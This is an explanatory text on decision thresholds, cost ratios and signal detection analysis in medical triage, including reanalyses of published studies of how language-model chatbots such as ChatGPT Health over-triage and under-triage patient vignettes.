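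The cost of a miss is therefore only the harm that the right advice would have prevented. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) illustrates this with a drug that prevents heart attacks but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. If the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, it is worth taking when a patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevents a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%.

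Costs can also differ between cases. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while refusing an honest one annoys the customer, which he values at a loss of about $20. Under his figures, it is worth refusing a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds 4%. Likewise, a triage service may need a lower threshold for a possible heart attack than for a possible broken wrist.

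### The best threshold on the evidence

Combining the break-even rule with Bayes' theorem gives a threshold on the likelihood ratio. The adviser should recommend action when the evidence is at least β* times as probable in an emergency as in a minor complaint, where

β* = [(1 − π)/π] · (C_FA/C_miss)

and π is the prevalence. Under the equal-variance Gaussian model, ln β = c · d′, so the best value of c is

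c* = ln β* / d′.

The table gives c* for an adviser with a d′ of 1.9, such as A or B from the earlier sections.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | 50% prevalence | 10% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0 | +1.16 | +2.05 |
| 5:1 | −0.85 | +0.31 | +1.20 |
| 10:1 | −1.21 | −0.06 | +0.84 |
| 20:1 | −1.58 | −0.42 | +0.47 |

Adviser A's threshold, c, is −0.70. At a cost ratio of 20:1, that threshold is too high if half the callers have an emergency and too low if only 2% do. Evaluators therefore need to state both the costs and the prevalence before they call a threshold misplaced.

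A badly placed threshold can make a good adviser worse than none. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms and half of callers need hospital, A's errors do as much harm as 0.70 false alarms per caller on average. The figure would be 0.50 for a recorded message that sent everyone to hospital, and 0.43 for A with its threshold in the best place.

The formula divides by d′, so the best threshold becomes more extreme as discrimination gets worse. At 10:1 and 2% prevalence, an adviser with a d′ of 0.5 should have a c of +3.2, which means sending almost nobody, because its evidence is too weak to override the base rate. A model that nearly always gives the same answer may therefore have a sensible threshold and very poor discrimination.

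### Splitting the cost in two

The expected cost per case is

π · C_miss · (1 − H) + (1 − π) · C_FA · FA.

The cost of an adviser's errors is the cost at the best threshold on its ROC curve plus any excess from using a different threshold. Moving the threshold can remove the excess, but only better discrimination can reduce the rest.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 callers have an emergency, and a miss counts as ten false alarms. Adviser A misses 50 emergencies, which count as 500 false alarms, and raises 3,600 actual false alarms, for a total of 4,100, or 0.41 per caller. Adviser B misses 400 emergencies and raises 450 false alarms, for a total of 4,450.

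| Adviser | Cost now | Cost at its best threshold | Excess from the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,100 | 3,247 | 853 |
| B | 4,450 | 3,247 | 1,203 |
| C | 4,275 | 4,265 | 10 |

Sending everybody would cost 9,000 and sending nobody 10,000, so all three advisers are worth having. Moving the threshold would remove 21% of A's cost and 27% of B's, but almost none of C's. C currently costs less than B, but if the hospital can move the threshold, B is the better choice because it would then cost about a quarter less than C.

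Researchers who test speaker recognition, software that decides whether two recordings are of the same voice, have long reported both figures. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (Brümmer and de Villiers, 2013) describes how the US standards institute NIST required both decisions and graded scores from each system. NIST ranked the systems by the cost of their decisions, and also calculated the lowest cost that any threshold could have achieved on the same scores.

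Brümmer and de Villiers combine costs and prevalence into one "effective prior", π·C_miss / [π·C_miss + (1 − π)·C_FA]. This is the prevalence that would give the same threshold if the two costs were equal. In 2010 NIST lowered the effective prior in its evaluation from about 0.092 to 0.001. Participants at first didn't know how to adjust their systems, and NIST underestimated how many test cases it needed. To avoid having too few cases, Brümmer and de Villiers recommend at least 30 misses and 30 false alarms at the threshold of interest. A misses one emergency in 20, so 30 misses would take about 600 emergencies.

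The machine learning paper *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) uses "calibration loss" for the part of the cost that adjusting a system's scores would remove, and treats the rest as a measure of discrimination. The term fits a system that states probabilities and acts on them at the break-even point, because any removable cost must then come from wrong probabilities. But a system with perfect probabilities can have the same removable cost if its developer chose the wrong cutoff.

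The split depends on how accurately the best threshold is estimated. The figures for A, B and C assume two normal curves of equal width. With graded scores, an evaluator can instead find the lowest cost on the measured ROC curve, but should choose the threshold on one set of cases and calculate its cost on another. Otherwise the threshold will partly fit chance variation in the test cases, which makes the achievable cost look too low and the excess too high.

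### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical studies often report net benefit, which counts gains instead of losses. For a threshold probability p_t, Vickers and colleagues define it as

net benefit = π · H − (1 − π) · FA · p_t/(1 − p_t).

The weight p_t/(1 − p_t) equals C_FA/C_miss, so at 10:1 each false alarm cancels a tenth of a hit. At 10% prevalence, A's net benefit is 0.095 − 0.036 = 0.059, which is as good as finding 5.9 emergencies per 100 callers with no false alarms. B's is 0.056 and C's is 0.057, while sending everybody scores 0.010 and sending nobody scores 0. Net benefit and expected cost rank systems in the same order if both are calculated with the same costs and prevalence.

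A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability, with one line for each system, one for acting on everyone and one for acting on no one. Vickers and colleagues give an invented example of men whose blood test suggests prostate cancer. One in ten of these men has a dangerous cancer, and doctors could use a second test, with a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, to decide who gets a biopsy. At a threshold probability of 10%, using the second test has a net benefit of 0.03, while giving everyone a biopsy and giving no one a biopsy both have a net benefit of zero. At 5%, the net benefit is 0.035 with the second test and 0.053 with a biopsy for everyone.

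The two lines cross at 6.9%, or a cost ratio of 13.5:1. A man who thinks a missed cancer is more than 13.5 times as bad as a needless biopsy should skip the second test and have the biopsy. The test separates the groups, with a d′ of about 1.0, but its fixed threshold is too high for him.

Vickers and colleagues warn against using the curve to choose a threshold. They say researchers should first agree on a reasonable range of thresholds by thinking about the harms, then check which option has the highest net benefit within that range. Their range for prostate biopsies stops at 20%, because they consider it unreasonable for anyone to require a higher risk before accepting a biopsy.

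For a system that states probabilities, a decision curve also reflects calibration, because wrong probabilities can put people on the wrong side of the cutoff. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, suggest adding a curve for the net benefit that the same scores could achieve with the best cutoff. The gap between the two curves is the net benefit lost to a misplaced threshold.

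Their simulation shows how large the gap can be. In it, 20% of people have a disease, and the model's scores average 0.6 for them and 0.4 for everyone else, with a standard deviation of 0.12 in each group. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even probability is 0.2. A doctor who reads the scores as probabilities and treats everyone above 0.2 will treat 95% of the healthy people, for a net benefit of about 0.01. Moving the cutoff to 0.5 on the same scores raises the net benefit to 0.12.

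### The same triage answers under three sets of costs

Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026) show in *IyawoBench v2.0* how much the costs can matter when comparing language models. They work for Iyawo Health, which runs a medical AI platform in Nigeria. Their benchmark has 200 invented patients with fevers, based on statistics from 19 Nigerian clinics. For each patient, a model chooses between treatment at the clinic, same-day referral to hospital and immediate referral. The right answer is treatment at the clinic for 40 patients, same-day referral for 60 and immediate referral for 100.

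The three models make very different errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B both refer all 100 emergencies immediately, but Claude also immediately refers 51 of the 60 same-day patients. Llama 3.3 70B immediately refers 34 of the 60 and keeps 21 at the clinic. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B refers only 23 of the 100 emergencies immediately and the other 77 later the same day.

Gabriel and Olawuyi scored these answers with three cost tables. One sets a very high penalty for missed emergencies, one sets a high penalty for needless referrals because hospitals are nearly full, and one is a compromise. Each table produced a different winner.

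| Costs | Lowest average cost | Next lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency-focused | Refer everyone immediately (0.70) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.91) |
| Hospitals nearly full | Llama 3.1 8B (1.31) | Refer everyone the same day (1.33) |
| Balanced | Llama 3.3 70B (1.86) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1.91) |

The balanced result doesn't follow from the published data. Applying the printed costs to the reported errors gives an average cost of 0.7 to 0.9 for Claude and 0.9 to 1.0 for Llama 3.3 70B, which reverses their order. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how urgently each model referred patients who needed no referral. Gabriel and Olawuyi's general point still holds, because models with such different errors are bound to change places under some set of costs, but the table is weak evidence about which model to use.

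The rankings also depend on the mix of patients. Gabriel and Olawuyi made half the cases emergencies to test safety hard, and this mix favours models that refer readily. Suppose instead that 1% of patients needed immediate referral, 9% needed same-day referral and 90% could stay at the clinic. With the same error rates and the printed balanced costs, Llama 3.1 8B would have the lowest cost of the three models, at 0.3 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.9 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.6 to 1.5 for Claude.

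That would favour the model that delays 77% of emergencies, which suggests something is wrong with the weights. The balanced table gives a weight of 8 to delaying an emergency until later in the day and 1 to a needless same-day referral. Yet Gabriel and Olawuyi write that such a delay is likely to be fatal in meningitis or severe sepsis. Few people would accept a probable death to avoid eight needless referrals. Gabriel and Olawuyi call their weights illustrative, however, and say a health system would need to set its own.

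IyawoBench compares the models only at their default thresholds. Calculating how much a different threshold could reduce each model's cost would require graded scores.

### Who should set the costs

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* that no single cost ratio is right for everyone. A crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic, an anxious parent and a public insurer could each reasonably want a different one.

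If nobody chooses a ratio, the model's default threshold still implies one. At 10% prevalence, A's threshold would be ideal if a miss were 34 times as bad as a false alarm, and B's if it were 2.4 times as bad. (Yamin and colleagues estimate such ratios from language models' behaviour, as a later section describes.)

Patients differ widely in how they weigh a treatment's harms against its benefits. Djulbegovic and colleagues consider people who have had a blood clot and could keep taking a drug that prevents four-fifths of further clots but causes major bleeding in 4.8% of patients. For someone who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking if the risk of another clot is above 5.9%. A typical patient considers a bleed about three-quarters as bad, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, and their threshold is 0.3%. If the risk is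 3%, a doctor should therefore advise this last group to take the drug and the others not to. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that guideline panels routinely recommend thresholds without including patients' values in the calculation.

Letting patients choose the threshold is also a problem, because false alarms affect other people. A needless trip to hospital wastes the patient's time, lengthens the queue for others and costs the insurer money. Patients have little reason to consider the queue, but insurers may give too little weight to a missed heart attack.

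Institutions may also care more about rare disasters than about average costs. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) compares thresholds for software that reads mammograms in terms of legal liability. Minimising the average loss leads the software to flag few examinations, because follow-up tests account for at least 84% of that loss. Minimising the average of the worst 5% of losses leads it to flag far more, including 71% of examinations done to investigate a suspected problem. Neither threshold is necessarily right for the patient, because a hospital's liability for a missed cancer is different from the harm to the woman who has it.

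In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) say that the trade-off in medical software should match the institution's policy. For a triage service, the health authority might sensibly set and publish a default cost ratio that callers can adjust within limits. Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system without a stated ratio ask for one or use a clearly stated default that puts safety first. Writing the ratio into a prompt may not be enough, because the four open models Liu and colleagues tested did not reliably follow stated costs.

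### Harms that resist a common scale

Some people object that a death and a wasted afternoon have no common unit, so any ratio between them is arbitrary. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning during breast irradiation* uses net benefit to compare ways of positioning patients for radiotherapy, but acknowledges that the gains and losses are usually unknown and impossible to measure. Djulbegovic and colleagues raise the related difficulty that doctors and patients often don't choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Some evidence suggests that theories that include regret predict doctors' thresholds better.

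One reply is that refusing to choose a ratio doesn't avoid the trade-off. Every yes-or-no adviser that makes both kinds of error has a threshold, and moving it would exchange some misses for false alarms. So someone has to decide, but that doesn't make any particular ratio correct. The ratio implied by a doctor's habits may also differ from the one the doctor would endorse after thinking about it.

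Many decisions need only a rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. At 10% prevalence, A has the lowest expected loss of the three advisers whenever a miss is more than nine times as bad, and it beats sending everyone to hospital until the ratio reaches 108. A clinic whose staff can agree only that the ratio is between 15 and 100 can still choose A. Setting A's threshold requires a more precise estimate, because the best c moves from −0.27 to −1.27 over that range.

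A clinic can also set a limit instead of weighing missed emergencies against unnecessary hospital visits. Millard and colleagues mention choosing a threshold to fit a fixed budget or to guarantee a minimum hit rate. If a clinic insists on catching 95% of emergencies, for example, A already does so while sending 40% of minor complaints to hospital, whereas C would have to send 55%.

Such a limit is easier to agree on, but it still implies how many false alarms are acceptable for each additional emergency caught, and that number changes with prevalence. At A's threshold, catching one more emergency means about 34 more false alarms if 10% of callers have an emergency, and about 184 if 2% do. A clinic that would accept 34 but not 184 should require a lower hit rate where emergencies are rare.

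## Advice on a scale of urgency with several thresholds

Triage advice usually has more than two levels. One four-level scale runs from A (stay at home, or keep an appointment already booked) through B (see a doctor within a week) and C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) to D (go to the emergency department now). An adviser with a single scale of evidence needs three thresholds to separate these levels, and one threshold can be too high while another is too low. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the reference label, the level the test's designers count as right, and over-triage means advising more urgent care than that label.

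### Perfect order, mostly wrong labels

Suppose twelve people call a triage service, three at each of four urgency levels, and the adviser's evidence ranks them from 1 (least urgent) to 12 (most urgent) without a mistake. Cut points at 3.5, 6.5 and 9.5 would label everyone correctly, but this adviser's are at 1.5, 3.5 and 6.5.

| Evidence scores | Right level | Adviser's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | A | A, B, B |
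| 4, 5, 6 | B | C, C, C |
| 7, 8, 9 | C | D, D, D |
| 10, 11, 12 | D | D, D, D |

Only four of the twelve labels (33%) are right, compared with an average of 25% from guessing. But the adviser never rates a less urgent caller above a more urgent one, so moving the cut points would correct every error.

A rank correlation measures the ordering separately from the exact matches. Kendall's τ_b (unrelated to the crossing point τ) compares callers in pairs. A pair is concordant if the more urgent caller has the more urgent label and discordant if the labels are the wrong way round. The formula is

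τ_b = (concordant − discordant) / √(pairs with different right levels × pairs with different labels).

Twelve callers make 66 pairs. The two callers have different correct levels in 54 pairs, different labels in 47, and both in 45. The labels put all 45 of those pairs in the right order, so Kendall's τ_b is 45/√(54 × 47), or 0.89. Random labels would give about 0.

The score is below 1 because the adviser gives D to both the urgent callers and the emergencies, so those nine pairs are tied. As with AUC, coarse labels can make the ordering look worse than the underlying evidence would support.

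### The cumulative-logit model

In practice the evidence for neighbouring levels overlaps. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explain the standard model for this using a survey question about whether the government should fund stem-cell research. Three cut points divide the range of underlying opinion into four answers, from "definitely not fund" to "definitely fund". The probability of an answer is the share of the opinion distribution between the cut points on either side of it. If opinions follow a standard normal curve and the second answer lies between cut points at −1 and 1, 68% of people will give it.

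The cumulative-logit model uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one. According to Agresti (1999), it had become the most popular of the newer models for ordered data in medical statistics. For triage, it gives

P(label at or below level k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(τ_k − η))),

where τ_k is the cut point just above level k and η is the average evidence for that kind of case. The probability of a B is the probability of "B or below" minus the probability of A. If η rises by the same amount, a, from each level to the next, then a measures discrimination, like the slope in the FLIPACT test of tool use.

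In the table below, a is 4, so the average evidence is 0, 4, 8 and 12 for levels A to D, and only the cut points change.

| Cut points | A right | B right | C right | D right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 10 (midway between levels) | 88% | 76% | 76% | 88% | 82% |
| 0, 4, 8 (all too low) | 50% | 48% | 48% | 98% | 61% |
| 0, 6, 12 (too far apart) | 50% | 86% | 86% | 50% | 68% |
| 4, 6, 8 (too close together) | 98% | 38% | 38% | 98% | 68% |

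The last two advisers have the same average accuracy but opposite faults. An adviser whose cut points are too far apart overuses the middle levels, so it tells some people with emergencies to wait and some people who could stay at home to seek care. ChatGPT Health, discussed in the next section, made errors at both ends of a nearly identical scale. Even with well-placed cut points, accuracy is lower at B and C than at the ends, because an error there can go in either direction. Poor accuracy in the middle therefore does not by itself show that a cut point is misplaced.

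Selker, van den Bergh and colleagues (2019), in *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings*, describe these patterns with two numbers. One shifts all the cut points together, and the other spreads them out or squeezes them. They simulated raters with identical evidence but different values of these numbers, chosen from the range estimated for 97 people in a memory experiment. The ratings looked very different, although the raters were equally good at telling the cases apart.

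### Fifteen chatbots and 112 psychiatric cases

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) separated how well real systems order cases by urgency from where they place the cut points between levels. They chose 28 combinations of a psychiatric condition and a risk, such as depression with a danger to dependent children. GPT-5.4 wrote 112 case descriptions, one for each combination at each of the four urgency levels. A psychiatrist checked them all and rejected none.

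Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote each vignette as a message from the patient or a relative. The messages had a median length of 564 words and included every clinically relevant fact. In each trial, a chatbot read one message and definitions of the four levels, then chose a level without asking questions. There were 1,680 trials across 15 chatbots. Six trials, five of which involved emergencies, produced no usable answer because two xAI models became unavailable before the researchers could repeat those trials.

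The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), choosing C in all 23. Of their 786 wrong labels, 763 were too urgent, and 95% of the 786 were off by only one level. Accuracy was 94% for emergencies, 52% for C, 46% for A and 20% for B. Averaged over the four levels, accuracy ranged from 42.0% for GPT-4o to 71.8% for Grok-4.

Splitting the scale at each cut point gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for that point. The figures below combine all the chatbots and are calculated from the published error counts and averages.

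| Advice at or above | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| B: see a doctor within a week | 100% | 54% |
| C: within 24 to 48 hours | 100% | about 42% |
| D: emergency department now | 94% | about 18% |

At the lower two cut points, the chatbots missed nobody who needed the more urgent advice, in 1,254 and 835 trials respectively. There would probably have been little risk if they had needed more evidence before giving that advice. Raising the threshold at the top cut point would be more dangerous, because the chatbots already missed some emergencies there.

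The choice of cut point can change the verdict on any triage tool. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed four studies of older, rule-based tools used by real patients. A Finnish symptom checker gave exactly the same level as a nurse in 53.7% of 877 assessments, but its triage was "safe" in 97.6%, where "unsafe" meant that the nurse considered the case urgent and the tool did not. Alamoudi and colleagues recalculated the errors in three of the studies at the same boundary, between self-care and contacting a professional. The results then varied less between studies, but still varied a good deal.

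### Different chatbots, different cut points

The combined figures hide different patterns of error. Each cell in the middle columns below gives the number of cases, out of 28, that a chatbot labelled correctly.

| Chatbot | A | B | C | D | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 2 | 7 | 28 | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 10 | 21 | 26 | 62.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 | 4 | 26 | 22 | 51.8% |
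| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 | 0 | 6 | 28 | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 13 | 10 | 27 | 67.9% |

GPT-5.4 seems to have all three cut points too low. It caught every emergency but also sent 21 of the 28 urgent (C) patients to the emergency department. Llama 4 Maverick's lower two cut points also look too low, because it gave most A and B patients more urgent advice than they needed. Its top cut point looks too high, because it gave six emergency patients only C-level advice. Making it more or less cautious overall would correct one of these faults and worsen the other.

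Each boundary also has its own ratio between the harm of advising too little urgency and the harm of advising too much. GPT-5.4 caught two more emergencies than Claude Sonnet 4 but sent 14 more urgent patients to the emergency department. If emergencies and urgent cases are equally common, and we ignore less urgent patients, GPT-5.4's cut point is better when a missed emergency is more than seven times as bad as a needless emergency visit. Many people would accept that ratio and so prefer GPT-5.4's cut point, even though its accuracy is 20 percentage points lower.

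Across all 15 chatbots, those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more (a rank correlation of −0.73 between under-triage and the lean towards urgency). This trade-off is expected if the chatbots discriminate about equally well but place their cut points differently.

Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B accounted for 14 of the 23 missed emergencies, spread over nine vignettes, which suggests a high top cut point. The other 13 chatbots' nine misses all came from two vignettes. One described a person with severe panic who had barely eaten for five days and could not stay safe without supervision. The other described sudden confusion in someone with advanced dementia. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots often noted such a collapse but chose C because the patient was not suicidal or violent. This pattern looks more like poor discrimination for one kind of emergency, and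 lowering the top cut point enough to catch these patients could send many others to hospital needlessly.

The 95% interval for the under-triage rate is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because so few vignettes produced the misses. The chatbots' stated confidence would not have helped a nurse find the missed patients, since it was "high" in 95.6% of the available ratings, including all 23 missed emergencies.

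### Three tests of ordering against cut points

Weilnhammer and colleagues ran three further analyses to test whether the errors came from poor ordering or misplaced cut points.

The simplest was the rank correlation between the correct and chosen levels. Kendall's τ_b lay between 0.785 and 0.867 for every chatbot, while the share of correct labels ranged from 42.0% to 71.6%. The two measures were only weakly correlated (0.225, p = 0.42). The chatbots therefore ordered the cases about equally well despite large differences in accuracy. Their ordering was good but not perfect, although ties between levels account for some of the shortfall, as in the example of the twelve callers.

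They also fitted cumulative-link models, the family that includes the cumulative-logit model. One version gave all the chatbots the same three cut points, and another gave each chatbot its own, which added 42 parameters. If the extra cut points made no real difference, the test statistic would average about 42, but it was 298 (p < 0.0001). Also giving each chatbot its own slope added 14 parameters, and the statistic for this change was only 12.2 (p = 0.59). The chatbots clearly differed in their cut points, but there was no evidence that they differed in discrimination.

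That result compares the chatbots with one another, so it can't show how much of their shared error a threshold change would remove. Fifteen advisers with equally poor discrimination would also have similar slopes. The relabelling test addresses this more directly.

A relabelling rule maps each label a chatbot gives to a label on the same scale. For example, it might change B to A and C to B, and leave A and D unchanged. The rule can merge levels but cannot reverse their order, so only 35 rules are possible on a four-level scale. For each chatbot, Weilnhammer and colleagues found the rule that maximised accuracy on the messages written by Claude Opus 4.6. They then applied that rule, unchanged, to the chatbot's answers to new messages that GPT-5.4 had written from the same vignettes.

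For the 13 chatbots still available, average accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points (95% interval 10.8 to 22.5), from 51.4% to 68.2%. Every chatbot improved, and none caught fewer emergencies. Since a relabelling rule adds no medical knowledge, much of the original error must have come from how the chatbots matched their judgements to the four levels.

The remaining 32% of errors are not all due to poor discrimination. A rule can't separate patients who have received the same label. In the example of the twelve callers, the best rule raises accuracy from 33% to 75% and stops there, because three urgent callers and three emergencies share the label D. Moving the adviser's actual cut points would separate them. (The choice between relabelling and other repairs is a later subject.)

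### A better score with one more missed emergency

Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the emergency hit rate fell by 3.6 points. The fall comes from a single vignette, the patient with severe panic, so it is far too small to show that the newer model is worse at catching emergencies. The gain in accuracy is much better supported, because Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly labelled 12 more A cases, 13 more B cases and four more C cases.

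Higher cut points could explain most of the change in the newer model, rather than a better understanding of psychiatry. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors averaged 0.61 of a level towards urgency, which implies that about four of them were two levels too urgent and the rest one level. Changing its Bs to As and its Cs to Bs would then raise its accuracy from 43% to about 71%, slightly above the newer model's 68%. The two models' rank correlations also differ by at most 0.08, because the correlations of all 15 chatbots fall within a range of that width.

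The relabelled Gemini 2.5 Pro would not be a better adviser, however. It would never recommend care within 24 to 48 hours, and it would tell the six urgent patients it had labelled correctly that they could wait up to a week. Gemini 3.1 Pro can still use all four levels. A developer choosing between them should compare the errors at each boundary and their consequences.

### Relabelling needs new patients and the right costs

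The new messages in the relabelling test described the same 112 patients in different words. The test therefore shows that the rules don't depend on one model's writing style, but it doesn't show that they would work for new patients, as Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge. With only 35 possible rules, severe overfitting seems unlikely, but a rule could still reflect the mix of cases that GPT-5.4 generated.

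Choosing a rule for its accuracy is also risky. The study had equal numbers of cases at every level. If urgent cases were instead three times as common as emergencies, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give a D to about 66 urgent patients for every 28 emergency patients. The most accurate rule would then change every D to a C, and the chatbot would send nobody to the emergency department. A service can guard against this by choosing the rule with the lowest expected loss or by requiring a minimum emergency hit rate.

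The chatbots' tendency towards urgency does not seem to depend on the four definitions in the prompt. In a separate run, the chatbots gave one sentence of advice in their own words without seeing the definitions, and another language model sorted the advice into levels. Accuracy was 58.9%, the emergency hit rate was 96.2%, and over-triage was still far more common than under-triage (39.6% of trials against 1.4%). Random variation also explains little of the error, because when 13 of the chatbots answered the same message three times, they gave the same label all three times in 91% of cases.

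All of these messages were complete and clearly written, unlike most real ones. A chatbot may rank cases by urgency less accurately when a confused or frightened person leaves out important facts, or when it has to ask for them. The study can't show how much of the error in those conversations would come from misplaced thresholds.

### Clinicians also disagree about the levels

The reference labels are uncertain. Fifty clinicians rated summaries of the vignettes, with five to eight ratings for each. Two clinicians who read the same summary chose the same level only 63% of the time. Their Fleiss' κ, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.50. They disagreed more about cases written as B or C than about those written as A or D, so some of the low accuracy on B and C cases may reflect unclear cases rather than bad advice. A chatbot and a clinician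 agreed 58% of the time, nearly as often as two clinicians did.

The clinicians' expertise in psychiatry is also uncertain, because the study recorded a specific specialty for only 12 of them, and just one of those was a psychiatrist. The clinicians spent an average of under two minutes on each vignette.

At least three-quarters of the clinicians agreed on a single level for 62 of the 112 vignettes. Scoring the chatbots against those labels instead of the original ones raised their accuracy on these cases by 10.8 percentage points and lowered over-triage from 36% to 23%, so more than a third of the apparent over-triage depended on the choice of labels. Most of the remaining errors were still over-triage, with 214 answers too urgent and 37 not urgent enough. Emergency under-triage was higher by the clinicians' labels, at 8.1%, than by the original ones.

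Clinicians tended to differ from the original labels in the same direction as the chatbots. They clearly agreed with one another on 11 vignettes written as B, and they put five of those at C. The relabelling rules treat the original labels as correct, so in cases like these five, a rule that changes a chatbot's C to a B would result in advice to wait up to a week when most clinicians would have the patient seen within two days.

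## The dispute over ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

ChatGPT Health, a chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises members of the public on how urgently they need medical care. A test published in *Nature Medicine* in February found that it told patients to go to hospital in fewer than half of its responses to emergency cases. Two other research teams have since worked with the same cases and disagree about the cause. One attributes much of the problem to an implicit preference for avoiding needless hospital visits, which would be a misplaced threshold. The other attributes much of it to the answer format the test required.

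### Sixty vignettes and 33 missed emergencies

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added objective findings, such as vital signs and blood tests. They presented each of these 60 vignettes to ChatGPT Health under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had given the patient false reassurance or a false alarm, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as limited insurance. This produced 960 responses, each from a new conversation.

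The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one letter, even if it would normally ask a question first. The options were A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24–48 hours) and D (go to the emergency department now). Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the correct answers and agreed closely (Fleiss' κ of 0.90). The main results come from the half of the vignettes that had a single correct answer.

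| Right level | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| B | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

ChatGPT Health chose C in all 33 missed emergencies. Its advice was too urgent in 83 of the 128 responses to people who could have stayed at home, but it never sent any of them to the emergency department.

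The emergencies came from only two scenarios. In the first, which accounted for 28 of the 33 misses, the patient had an asthma attack that had not settled after four doses from an inhaler. In the second, the patient had diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Ramaswamy and colleagues later added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery from the heart. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses to these added cases.

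### The case for cut points set too far apart

Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the errors at both ends of the scale mainly to central-tendency bias, a pull towards the middle. They suggest that training data may contain too few cases at the extremes. On a scale with three cut points, such a bias would mean that the lowest cut point is too low and the highest is too high.

If that were the whole explanation, ChatGPT Health would rarely send C patients to the emergency department, but it sent 22% of them. The invented adviser in the previous section whose cut points were too far apart missed half of the emergencies but sent fewer than 2% of C patients to the emergency department.

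The table below, calculated from the published counts under the equal-variance model, shows this more fully by comparing neighbouring levels. The hit rate comes from patients just above each boundary and the false-alarm rate from patients just below it.

| Boundary | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B or above | 94% | 65% | 1.15 | −0.96 |
| C or above | 99% | 1% | 4.66 | +0.09 |
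| D | 48% | 22% | 0.74 | +0.41 |

The signs of c fit the explanation, because the lowest cut point is too low and the highest is too high. But d′ is also poor at both of these boundaries. If the top cut point were at the midpoint, ChatGPT Health would catch 64% of these emergencies and send 36% of the C patients to the emergency department.

The totals by medical specialty in Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplementary tables show that 22 of the 35 false alarms among C patients came from one scenario, a person with sudden weakness on one side of the face. ChatGPT Health sent that patient to the emergency department in 22 of 32 responses, but sent the asthma patient in only 4 of 32. Caution about facial weakness is understandable because it can be a sign of stroke. But the physicians labeled the asthma patient as more urgent, so ChatGPT Health ranked the two in the wrong order, and moving the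 threshold cannot correct that.

A model can mention a warning sign in its explanation and still give it too little weight in its decision, so ChatGPT Health's explanations don't establish that its only fault was a threshold set too high. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, the hospital's announcement of the study, reports that the tool often recognised dangerous findings in its explanations and still reassured the patient. In one asthma response, it noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but also that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". If raised carbon dioxide counts for too little in the decision, the case ranks too low, which is a fault of discrimination even if the model can explain what the sign means.

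### What blood tests and vital signs changed

Adding objective findings raised ChatGPT Health's accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, but the effect differed along the scale.

| Response | Symptoms and history only | With objective findings |
|---|---|---|
| A patients told to see a doctor | 61 of 64 (95%) | 22 of 64 (34%) |
| B patients told to see a doctor | 58 of 64 (91%) | 62 of 64 (97%) |
| C patients sent to the emergency department | 25 of 80 (31%) | 10 of 80 (13%) |
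| D patients sent to the emergency department | 17 of 32 (53%) | 14 of 32 (44%) |

ChatGPT Health could not distinguish A patients from B patients at all without objective findings, but d′ at that boundary was about 2.3 when it had them. Much of the over-triage therefore came from missing information, which changing the threshold would not have supplied. For example, the advice to a patient with a sore throat was too urgent in 13 of 16 responses when the message contained no test results, and in none of 16 when it included a negative test for a bacterial infection. The physicians labeled both cases A, though a doctor who had only the first message might well want to do the test.

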